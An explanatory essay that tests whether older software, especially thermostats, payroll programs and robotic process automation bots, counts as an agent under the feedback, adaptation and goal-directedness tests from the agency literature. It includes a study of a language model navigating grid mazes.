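# Were Earlier Algorithmic Systems Already Agents? Software Robots, Recommenders, Trading Algorithms, Malware and Control Software

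## What does it mean to call a program an agent?

In computer science, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Researchers were already calling some software "agents" in the early 1990s, but they disagreed about which programs qualified. The disagreement matters again because companies now sell "AI agents", language models that browse the web, write files and run other programs. To judge how new these products are, we need to know whether older software was already an agent.

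A payroll program reads hours and pay rates and works out what a company owes each employee. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. A video recommender reads a record of what someone has watched and picks the next video. All three take input and produce output, but hardly anyone would say that the payroll program acts. The recommender seems a better candidate, though it is hard to say what it has that the payroll program lacks. Complexity alone can't be the difference, because the thermostat is also a better candidate than the payroll program, despite being far simpler.

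Calling a program an agent is a claim about action and goals, not about consciousness or moral standing. Someone can call a thermostat an agent without believing that it feels anything.

Five families of older software are worth testing because they all do things without a person approving each step. Robotic process automation (RPA) software follows a script to operate other programs through their user interfaces. For example, it can open an invoice, copy the total, paste it into an accounts form and submit the form. Recommender systems choose which items to show a user, usually to raise a measure such as watch time. Trading algorithms decide when to buy and sell on financial markets and send the orders themselves. Self-spreading malware includes worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer without a user's help. Control software steers machines, from aircraft and spacecraft to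 driverless cars.

### Policies, rewards and loops

Each of these systems follows a rule, usually called a policy, that maps what it observes to what it does. A thermostat's policy is to heat if the reading is below the setting and otherwise not to. Other policies are far too big to write out as a table. Russell and Norvig (1995) estimate in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, that a table of moves for an agent that only plays chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Programmers therefore write a compact procedure that computes each move when it is needed.

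People write some policies by hand and produce others through machine learning, in which a procedure written by developers adjusts the policy using data or experience. This adjustment is called training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action in advance. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes developers using this method on language models, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Developers often stop training a system before they deploy it. Its policy is then frozen, so it still responds to what the system observes but no longer changes.

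A system's horizon is how many steps ahead it counts rewards when choosing an action. With a horizon of H steps, it tries to maximize the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ for the one after, and so on. Suppose a recommender's reward is minutes watched, and it has two videos to choose from. The first would keep a viewer watching for ten minutes today, but they wouldn't return tomorrow. The second would keep them watching for six minutes today and bring them back for eight more tomorrow. The recommender picks the first video if its horizon is one day, but the second if its horizon is two days, because the second video's total is then fourteen minutes and the first's is still ten.

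The example contains a feedback loop, because what the recommender does today changes what happens to it tomorrow. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. Engineers call the system closed loop if the influence runs in a full circle, and open loop if the circle is broken. The thermostat is one of the textbook's early examples of a closed loop.

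A language-model agent also runs in a loop. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. By itself, it answers and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in software called scaffolding and connect it to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's interface. The model then chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, summarizes this as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

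### When every program is an agent

Russell and Norvig's definition is much broader. They count as an agent anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors, such as a robot's cameras, and acting on it through effectors, such as the robot's motors. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, a software agent takes in keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* still starts from systems that perceive and act on their environment, and adds some autonomy, specific goals and the use of tools.

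Several of the textbook's examples resemble systems in the five families. It describes a refinery controller that reads temperatures and pressures and opens and closes valves, a program that scans online news and shows each customer the interesting items, and an automated taxi, which was beyond the technology available in 1995. But the same chapter treats the square-root function on a calculator as "a very simple agent", which perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. It also counts a clock as an agent, though a degenerate one because it perceives nothing.

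Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that whether a program counts as an agent depends on what one takes the environment, sensing and acting to be. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, sensing is receiving input, and acting is producing output, then every program is an agent, even a payroll program. The word would then no longer distinguish some programs from others.

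In *What is an agent?*, Nwana (1996) complained that almost "any old software" could be recast as agent-based, and noted that one classification counted a fax machine's redial function as an agent. He also quoted Lenny Foner, who had earlier found most commercial "agents" barely autonomous, "unless a regularly-scheduled batch job counts".

Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They concede in the later edition that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but say the description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. This is a reasonable answer for calculators, but it is less useful for a recommender or a trading algorithm, because people disagree about whether describing these systems as agents helps.

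### The feedback test

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that some programs would fail. They began with things that plainly act, such as people, most animals and some mobile robots, added software agents and the simulated creatures of artificial-life research, and looked for what these have in common. Their definition of an autonomous agent comes apart into five conditions:

- The system sits inside an environment and is part of it.
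- It senses that environment and acts on it. Their discussion adds that nobody else should have to feed it its input or interpret its output.
- It does this over time. A software agent, once someone has started it, typically runs until it stops itself.
- It pursues its own agenda. "Own" is weaker than it sounds, since goals that a designer built in count just as well as drives that evolution supplied.
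- Its actions affect what it senses later.

Most of these requirements, read loosely, fit any program. Every program sits inside a computer, takes input, produces output, and has a job that somebody designed it to do. Franklin and Graesser rule out ordinary software with the two requirements that are harder to stretch, which are that the system keeps going over time and that its actions come back to it as later input. Together these make up the feedback test, which a system passes if it acts over time and its actions affect what it senses later. We can apply the test by asking whether the system's later input would differ if it had acted differently at one moment, with everything else the same.

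A thermostat meets every condition of the definition. With the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 18, it switches the heating on. This warms the room, so the thermostat's next readings are higher than they would otherwise have been, and it switches the heating off at 20 degrees. It does this all winter, in pursuit of a goal that its designer gave it. Franklin and Graesser accept the result with some amusement, since a thermostat has only one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure". A bacterium also meets the definition.

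The payroll program fails on both counts. The pay slips it prints would not normally change the hours and rates it reads next month. It also runs once and then, as Franklin and Graesser put it, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. Elsewhere in the paper, they consider a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day of each month, and they leave the matter open. A program with a timer has at least some claim to run over time, as does Foner's batch job, so the missing feedback is the stronger reason not to call the payroll program an agent.

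Two programs that do the same task can get different results on the test, as Franklin and Graesser's spell checkers show. One that a writer runs on a finished document reads the text, reports the errors and stops, so it fails for the same reasons as the payroll program. One that watches the writer type and corrects mistakes immediately "might well be an agent". Its corrections become part of the text it goes on reading, and the writer may respond by carrying on or by changing a word back. Sumpy, a program that looks after a Unix file system, passes more clearly. It moves through the directories, compresses and backs up files, and sleeps when the machine is busy. Its changes to the files affect what it finds the next time it looks. Franklin and Graesser also class computer viruses as agents.

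Many people will object to calling a thermostat an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to the intuition that it is not a true agent, because it only reacts and has no internal mechanism for evaluating alternatives. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires an agent to have five elements, including some weighing of what matters in the situation, and excludes the thermostat even though it senses the effect of its own switching. The thermostat also fails the adaptation test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

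Franklin and Graesser probably would not have objected, because they wanted to define the broadest class of agents. They said this class was too large to be useful and expected others to define narrower classes of agents that learn, plan or move between machines. But the thermostat does conflict with another claim in their paper. They say that every agent under their definition is goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment, yet a thermostat does only that. Either the explanation is too strong or the thermostat should not have qualified as an agent. The explanation is easier to give up, because the definition itself requires only an agenda, which can be built in.

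### An agent in which environment?

Franklin and Graesser argue that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras, for example, is not an agent in a dark room but becomes one in a lit room, with no change to its parts or program. On their reading, Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as" covers any system that senses and acts in at least one environment. Franklin and Graesser's own definition requires someone to name the environment first.

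The choice of environment can change whether a program counts as an agent, perhaps more than they allowed when they thought that most ordinary programs would fail however broadly the environment was defined. If the payroll program's environment includes the whole company, its output can change its later input. For example, if the program underpays people and some of them resign, next month's input will have fewer names in it. If the program also has a timer, it arguably meets both conditions.

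One way to exclude the stretched payroll program is through the definition's requirement that an agent act "so as to" affect what it senses. If this means only that the effect occurs, the program qualifies. If the effect must serve the system's goal, the program doesn't qualify, because it can calculate this month's pay correctly regardless of who resigns afterwards. A thermostat still does, because it can reach its goal only by changing the temperature it will later read. The stricter reading seems closer to what people mean by acting, but it requires us to say what the system's goal is, and Franklin and Graesser base their own verdicts on the first, purely causal reading.

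Even a thermostat's goal is hard to identify. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, consider a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever it senses. One could say its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, but by the same reasoning one could say a rock's goal is to roll down a hill. They argue that an observer has to settle four things before calling a system an agent: what its goals are, where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call a set of these choices a reference frame, and hold that nobody can measure a system's agency without one.

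The broken thermostat also shows an unstated requirement of the feedback test. Its output still warms the room around its sensor, but the sensor's reading no longer affects the switch, so the device has become open loop. To pass the test, a system's actions must change its later input, and that input must affect what it does next.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible, and suggest that a frame might be justified by how well it predicts or explains what a system does. That standard counts against treating the rock as an agent, since gravity and the slope already explain where it goes. The video recommender is a harder case. If its environment is only the catalogue of videos, its choices don't affect its later input, because a video stays the same however often the recommender picks it. If its environment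 includes the viewers, its input next week is partly a record of what it chose to show them this week.

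## How can agency be tested for?

A thermostat passes the feedback test, but people who don't accept it as an agent often say it doesn't really want a warm room. Inspecting the thermostat can't settle this, and intuitions about wanting differ, so several researchers have tried to replace intuition with a test that someone could carry out, or at least work through on paper.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the idea behind most of these tests. He described three ways to predict what something will do. On the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and its physical make-up. On the design stance, we rely on what its designer built it to do. On the intentional stance, we treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and chose its actions accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program usually takes the intentional stance. They assume it wants to win and so expect it to defend its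 queen, without needing to know anything about its code. Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Attributing a goal to a falling stone doesn't help us predict its motion. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already predict. A thermostat is harder to classify. We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that tries to keep the temperature near the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Whether it helps to treat a system as an agent may also depend on who is predicting its behavior, since an engineer with a circuit diagram has less use for talk of goals than a tenant does.

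### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Any system can be described either way, so they ask which kind of description makes its observed behaviour more probable. If both kinds start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

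where A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over all of them, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had the triangle heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. The device descriptions had it choose each move based only on its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions were favoured by a factor of more than 200 million. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions were favoured by a factor of about 900. The agent descriptions were also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach at all.

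These verdicts depend on which descriptions are on the list. The test classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals an agent could have. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to a different one. The test classified it as an agent if the agent descriptions allowed a change of goal, and as a device otherwise.

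*Discovering Agents*, the 2022 paper by Kenton and colleagues that introduced the adaptation test, raises two objections to this method. First, a system with very few possible behaviours already has a very short description, so adding a goal can't make it shorter. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a lucky accident for pursuit of a goal, as with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock may not be the best example, because "it stays where it is" is also a short description, and Orseau and colleagues' comparison might well class the rock as a device. But the general worry seems right. If a system's complicated behaviour happened to suit some goal, watching it for longer in the same circumstances wouldn't reveal that this was an accident.

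### Changing what an action does

The adaptation test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. It deals with accidents by covering circumstances that the system may never meet. A company that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

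Kenton and colleagues work through the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and the left-hand square with probability 0.1.

If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can go right as intended and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its chance of success is therefore 0.70, against 0.30 if it chooses left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and the mouse does better by choosing left. Making the ice much more slippery also makes left the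 better choice, but if both changes are made together, right is better again.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if the mouse chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues start with three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese. They then add a mechanism variable behind each one, which sets how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism behind the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism behind getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can then find out which variable is a decision as follows:

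1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether any remaining mechanism responds. The mouse's policy responds to changes in the ice and in the location of the cheese. The ice doesn't respond to anything.
2. Check what the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the experimenter makes its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
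3. Cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. The mouse now stops adapting to the location of the cheese, which shows that it was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.
4. Label the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal (the "utility") that the decision serves. The position is neither.

The mouse has to be able to find out about each change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine it playing the game many times with the change in place throughout, learning from earlier rounds. They prove that the procedure gives the right labels under several assumptions, including that an agent always picks the best available policy. When those assumptions don't hold, the procedure can make mistakes, such as treating a person and a robot who share a goal as a single agent.

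Other researchers have built on the test. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on it, leaving aside whether a system experiences anything. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what a system needs to adapt. They proved that, in almost all tasks of a certain type, a system that chooses well under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what in its environment. The proof covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying images, so it doesn't apply to the mouse, which changes its own position, or to a thermostat, which changes the room.

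### A heater that cools

Suppose someone replaces the heater that a thermostat controls with a cooler. The thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, so it switches the cooler on. The room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the cooler running. It doesn't change its policy when its action has a different effect, so it fails the adaptation test. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have wired the switch the other way round, so the thermostat together with its creation process, meaning the design work that produced it, passes the test.

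A frozen policy also fails the test alone but passes together with its training process. The policy generally won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but its developers would get a different policy if they trained it again in the changed environment.

This is where the adaptation test differs most from the method of Orseau and colleagues. One of their examples is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, which can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, so they regard it as a strong candidate for the intentional stance. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would go on collecting territory, and "it wants to win" would no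 longer predict its moves well. The network would therefore fail a test that changes the rules, even though it looks like an agent under the rules it trained on.

Kenton and colleagues regard the need to consider how a system was created as an insight, though they admit it may seem inconvenient. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is plausible for the Go network. Its moves tend towards winning because training adjusted it until they did, and someone who looked only at the finished network could not explain this. Anyone who wants to know what a system is likely to bring about therefore has good reason to look at its training.

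The drawback is that the verdict now depends on where the analyst draws the boundary, and many more systems pass when the boundary is wide. Suppose the bank starts to read the payroll program's payment figures as cents instead of dollars. The program sends the same figures as before and everyone is underpaid, so it fails the test on its own. But its programmers would have written it differently if they had known about the bank's change, so the program passes when it is tested together with its creation process. Almost anything that people make for a purpose would pass this way, so the wide version of the test can't separate a thermostat from a payroll program.

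Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the choice of variables changes the answer. An engineer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the analyst includes all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If the analyst leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision. If the analyst leaves out the readings, the blueprint is again the decision, but the goal is to produce a particular thermometer. They find each answer reasonable because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But it was people who made that decision, not the thermometer, which only displays a number.

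The thermostat, the payroll program and the Go network all pass when we include the process that created them, but software does a much larger share of the adapting for the network. Engineers would notice the change and think of a new design for the thermostat or the payroll program. People would have to restart the Go network's training, but the training software would find the new policy.

The period over which a system is tested also matters. A system that retrains itself every night has a fixed policy on any given afternoon but adapts over a month. Likewise, the mouse passes only because it gets many rounds in which to learn. In a single round it can't know that someone has moved the cheese, so it goes the wrong way, just as the thermostat does.

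### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticize the adaptation test for giving only a yes or a no. They also object that it leaves the idea of a mechanism undefined. An analyst can draw what is essentially the same causal model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the drawing that has them. They went back to Dennett's idea about prediction and turned it into a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

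MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | o) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here o is what the system observes before a decision, d is what it then does, and n is the number of options it had. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. Each m is a model of how something pursuing a particular goal would behave. For every level of success at the goal, there is one model that acts as randomly as it can while still reaching that level, so the set includes models that pursue the goal badly as well as ones that pursue it perfectly. The score is how much better the most accurate of these models predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

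MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for a mouse on a floor without ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse, which can tell where it is, goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictive model assigns a probability of 80% to the mouse going towards the cheese, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

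We can score thermostats the same way. Suppose the room is too cold at half of the readings and too warm at the other half, and treat each reading as a separate decision with the goal of bringing the room closer to the setting. A working thermostat always does the right thing and scores 0.69, even though it fails the adaptation test. A broken thermostat that always heats is right half the time and scores 0. The thermostat connected to the cooling machine does the wrong thing every time and also scores 0.69, because under MEG, reliable failure counts as just as unlikely to be an accident as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

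The score also depends on which goal the analyst chooses. If the goal is to keep the heater on, the broken thermostat gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They advise treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and a low score may only mean that the analyst chose the wrong variables. Achieving an easy goal provides less evidence than achieving a hard one. In one of their simulations, widening the target from one square to four cut the score of a perfect policy from 37.8 to 18.9.

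### Tests on neural networks

A low score for goal-directedness is also ambiguous because a system may pursue a goal but lack the skill to reach it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate goal-directedness from skill in GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. They gave it text maps of grids with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids, 7 squares by 7, and about 79% on grids of 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

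Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only these runs might wonder whether the model's goal was to reach the square, to collect keys, or both.

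The researchers then trained a small classifier to infer, from the model's internal activity, what the model represented as being in each square. The resulting maps got only about 70% of squares right, but they helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of the grid. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers could change the model's choices only by altering its activity in all layers at once, and they haven't yet shown that these maps cause its moves.

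*From Prediction to Self* (2026) describes experiments on much simpler networks and a measure called agency gain. The gain is how much the squared error in predicting a system's next observation drops when the prediction also uses the system's latest action. For example, if knowing whether the heater is on cuts the squared error in predicting the next temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, the gain is 0.8. As a control, the experimenters replace a network's actions with random noise that has the same average, spread and rhythm. The paper's definition of agency also requires a separate check that the action causes the change in what the system observes. This procedure is close to a measured version of the feedback test, and an ordinary thermostat would presumably do well on it. It doesn't show whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

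### Does the frame decide the answer?

All of these methods need someone to make choices before the calculation starts. Orseau and colleagues need a list of possible goals, Kenton and colleagues need a set of variables, and MacDermott and colleagues need a target. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their case is that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese in a small maze may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also consider two mice that watch each other. If the first moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to do. The calculations quickly become too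 large to carry out.

The example of the two mice shows that goal-directedness can be very hard to measure, but as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, it may still exist. The point about describing goals is harder to answer. An experimenter could rule out some descriptions of the mouse's goal by offering it other food or moving the cheese to another maze, but there will always be finer distinctions that no experiment has tested.

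Abel and colleagues go further and argue that every part of agency, not only goals, depends on a reference frame. They quote Kenton and colleagues' own statement that discovering an agent is relative to a choice of variables. They also apply the argument to adaptation. Suppose a thermostat has an extra rule that reverses its switch if the room gets colder after it turns the machine on. This thermostat copes with the cooling machine. We could say that it changed its policy when its action had a different effect, and so passes the adaptation test. We could equally say that it followed one slightly longer policy all along. On Abel and colleagues' account, neither answer is correct until we choose a frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof is still to come.

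Some researchers would rather not rely on an observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that on accounts like Dennett's, the answer may vary with how much agency the observer assumes. It favours looking for agency in how a system starts its own actions, through laws that hold for the system as a whole and affect its parts. However, it sets aside how a system determines its own boundary, so it might not tell us whether to count the thermostat's designers.

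Abel and colleagues are probably right that no test works without a frame, but a test can still give a definite result once the frame is fixed. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, and it isn't a matter of opinion once we have chosen the ground as the frame. Similarly, if we take the thermostat to be the box on the wall, and count only a change in its switching rule as adapting, then an ordinary thermostat fails the adaptation test whoever applies it. The main danger is changing the frame partway through a comparison. Someone who tests a scripted program alone, and then tests a recommender together with the process that retrains it, will find a large difference between them, partly because they drew the boundary differently.

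## Are scripted software robots agents?

In robotic process automation, people decide nearly everything in advance. They specify the steps, the rules and the fields to fill in, and a program, usually called a bot, follows these instructions. But some bots also log into a company's systems at night and approve expense claims without supervision, which seems much more like acting than what a thermostat does.

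The engineering association IEEE (2017), in its *Guide for Terms and Concepts in Intelligent Process Automation*, defines robotic process automation (RPA) as a "preconfigured software instance" that uses business rules and "predefined activity choreography" to do work in one or more unrelated software systems. Wewerka and Reichert (2020) quote this definition in *Robotic Process Automation*, a review of 63 publications. The definition also includes "autonomous execution", which is compatible with predefined activity because a bot can run without supervision while following a plan that somebody else wrote in full. It also includes "human exception management", meaning that people deal with whatever the plan doesn't cover. Wewerka and Reichert found no other definition that mentioned this.

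### How a bot enters an invoice

Suppose a company receives invoices as PDFs. A clerk opens each one, reads the supplier's name and the total, types them into a form in the accounting program and clicks Submit. People in the field call this a swivel-chair process, because the clerk keeps turning from one system to another. Most of the automated processes in Wewerka and Reichert's review were of this kind.

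A developer can automate the clerk's work by writing out the steps or recording someone doing them, as *WorkflowLLM* (2024) notes. Both methods produce a script. When the script runs, the bot clicks, types and reads the screen much as the clerk did. The underlying programs don't change, according to *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020), so a company can automate work on old software without rebuilding it.

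The bot has to find the right field every time. UiPath's *About Selectors*, part of a large RPA vendor's documentation, explains that the bot uses a selector, a stored description of the path from the program's main window down to the element it needs. For our bot, this might be "the window titled Accounts, then the form named New Invoice, then the text box named Total". *Setting Up Selectors*, from the rival vendor Sherpa RPA, explains that Sherpa's tool usually writes selectors itself while recording a user's actions. The developer still has to check that each selector relies on something constant. If a selector relies on a window title that includes today's date, for example, it will stop matching tomorrow.

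The invoices wait in a queue, each with a status such as "new", "done" or "failed". According to UiPath's *About Queues and Transactions*, the developer decides when the script changes a status. The developer also writes the business rules. Our bot might submit an invoice if the total is under $1,000 and matches an order, and otherwise leave it for a manager.

UiPath distinguishes two ways a queued item can fail. If the accounting program stops responding, the bot can't find the field it should fill in. UiPath's *Business Exception vs Application Exception* classes this as a technical error, and the item can be retried later. If an invoice is missing half the supplier's phone number, retrying won't help, so UiPath doesn't retry such items by default and suggests telling a person instead.

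UiPath calls a bot attended if it works alongside the person who starts it. In its example, a worker supplies a password and the bot fills in and submits an expense report. UiPath warns developers not to give an attended bot any permissions that its user lacks. If the bot could also approve reports, the user could pause it after it had logged in and approve whatever they liked. A schedule or an event starts an unattended bot, which usually has its own account. UiPath's example is a bot that approves any expense report that meets a fixed rule, such as being under a certain amount.

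### The same script, run once or left running

Suppose a clerk puts ten invoices in a folder and starts the bot. The script lists the files, enters each invoice and stops within ten minutes. If the bot mistypes the third total, the figures on the fourth invoice stay the same. The bot's actions don't change the invoices it reads later, and it doesn't keep running, so it fails the feedback test for the same reasons as the payroll program.

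Someone could object that the bot's environment is the screen, not the pile of invoices. When the bot clicks New Invoice, a form appears, and the bot looks for the Total field in it. Without that click, it would have found no such field and stopped with an error. Its actions therefore affect what it senses a second later, which in turn affects what it does. On this view, even a single run has feedback, and the bot fails Franklin and Graesser's definition only if ten minutes is too short to count as acting over time, for which they don't set a minimum.

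Now suppose the developer puts the same steps in a loop. Every minute, for months, the bot fetches the oldest invoice with the status "new" from the queue, enters it in the accounts and changes the status to "done". If it failed to change the status of one invoice, it would get the same invoice again a minute later, and the company might pay the supplier twice. The bot's later input now depends on its earlier actions, so it has a good claim to pass. It may even pass on the stricter reading, which requires the effect to serve the system's goal, because changing the status keeps the bot from entering an invoice twice.

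Running a script on a timer can change whether it counts as an agent, even if nobody adds a loop or otherwise alters the code. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, describe a bot that collects patients' breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website. It reads a spreadsheet, picks out the patients whose status is "pending", and updates each patient's status afterward. It also records which reports it has downloaded so that it won't fetch them again. If a doctor runs the script once, it works through the list and stops, but if a timer runs it every night, each night's updates help determine the next night's list.

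The verdict also depends on treating the queue or spreadsheet as part of the bot's environment. If we count it as part of the bot, a status is just a note in the bot's own memory, and nothing the bot does affects which invoices arrive. I favour treating a commercial queue as part of the environment, since other bots may take work from it and people can review its items. The argument is weaker for a private file that only one script reads.

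A timer can turn a program into an agent under the feedback test. The test concerns what a program does in its surroundings, which depends on how people deploy it as well as on how they wrote it. Deployment also affects how much harm a fault can do. A faulty script that runs once may enter one invoice wrongly, whereas a bot that polls a queue and fails to update it could enter the same invoice every minute until somebody notices.

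A bot can run without supervision and still fail the test. An unattended bot might start whenever an invoice arrives by email, enter that invoice and stop. Nobody approves its steps, but no run affects the next, so it fails for the same reason as the bot the clerk started by hand.

### When a button moves

Adding a loop or a timer doesn't help the bot pass the adaptation test, because the bot still follows the same steps even if an update to the accounting program changes the Submit button.

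If the button only moves to the other side of the form, the bot may still find it, because its selector matches an element by name, wherever it is. A cruder script that always clicked the same spot would miss the button.

If the update renames the button "Save", the selector may no longer match anything. The bot stops with an error, and any retry of the invoice fails the same way. Eventually a person has to look at it. UiPath lists minor layout changes, new labels and changing element IDs among the usual reasons automations break.

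A worse case is an update that keeps the button's name and position but makes it save a draft instead of submitting the invoice. The bot clicks it as before and sets the status to "done". No error appears, and the suppliers don't get paid.

The adaptation test applies to this last change because the bot's action now has a different effect. The bot fails the test because it doesn't change its policy. Stopping when the button has a new name isn't a change of policy either, since the instruction to stop and report an error was in the software from the start. Nor is finding a button that has moved, since the bot is still following its original rule to click whatever is named "Submit".

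Developers can prepare a bot for changes they expect. The RPA Challenge, a popular exercise, uses a web form whose fields change places in every round. For *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) built a UiPath bot that completed the exercise in all ten runs. The bot could handle the moving fields because its developer had already worked out how to find them, spending about 15 minutes correcting selectors that picked out the wrong elements.

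UiPath also offers "semantic selectors", which do some of this work. The developer describes an element by its purpose, for example "the button that submits the form", and the software looks for something that fits. Our bot could then still find the button after its label changed from "Submit" to "Save". But the script would still determine what happens before and after the click. If the button only saved a draft, the bot would presumably keep pressing it.

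Like the payroll program, the bot passes if we count the people who maintain it as part of the system, since they would rewrite the script. In RPA, however, these people help run the system day to day as well as design it. Under IEEE's definition, they handle exceptions. The staff do the adapting, though one could say that the bot and its staff adapt as a whole.

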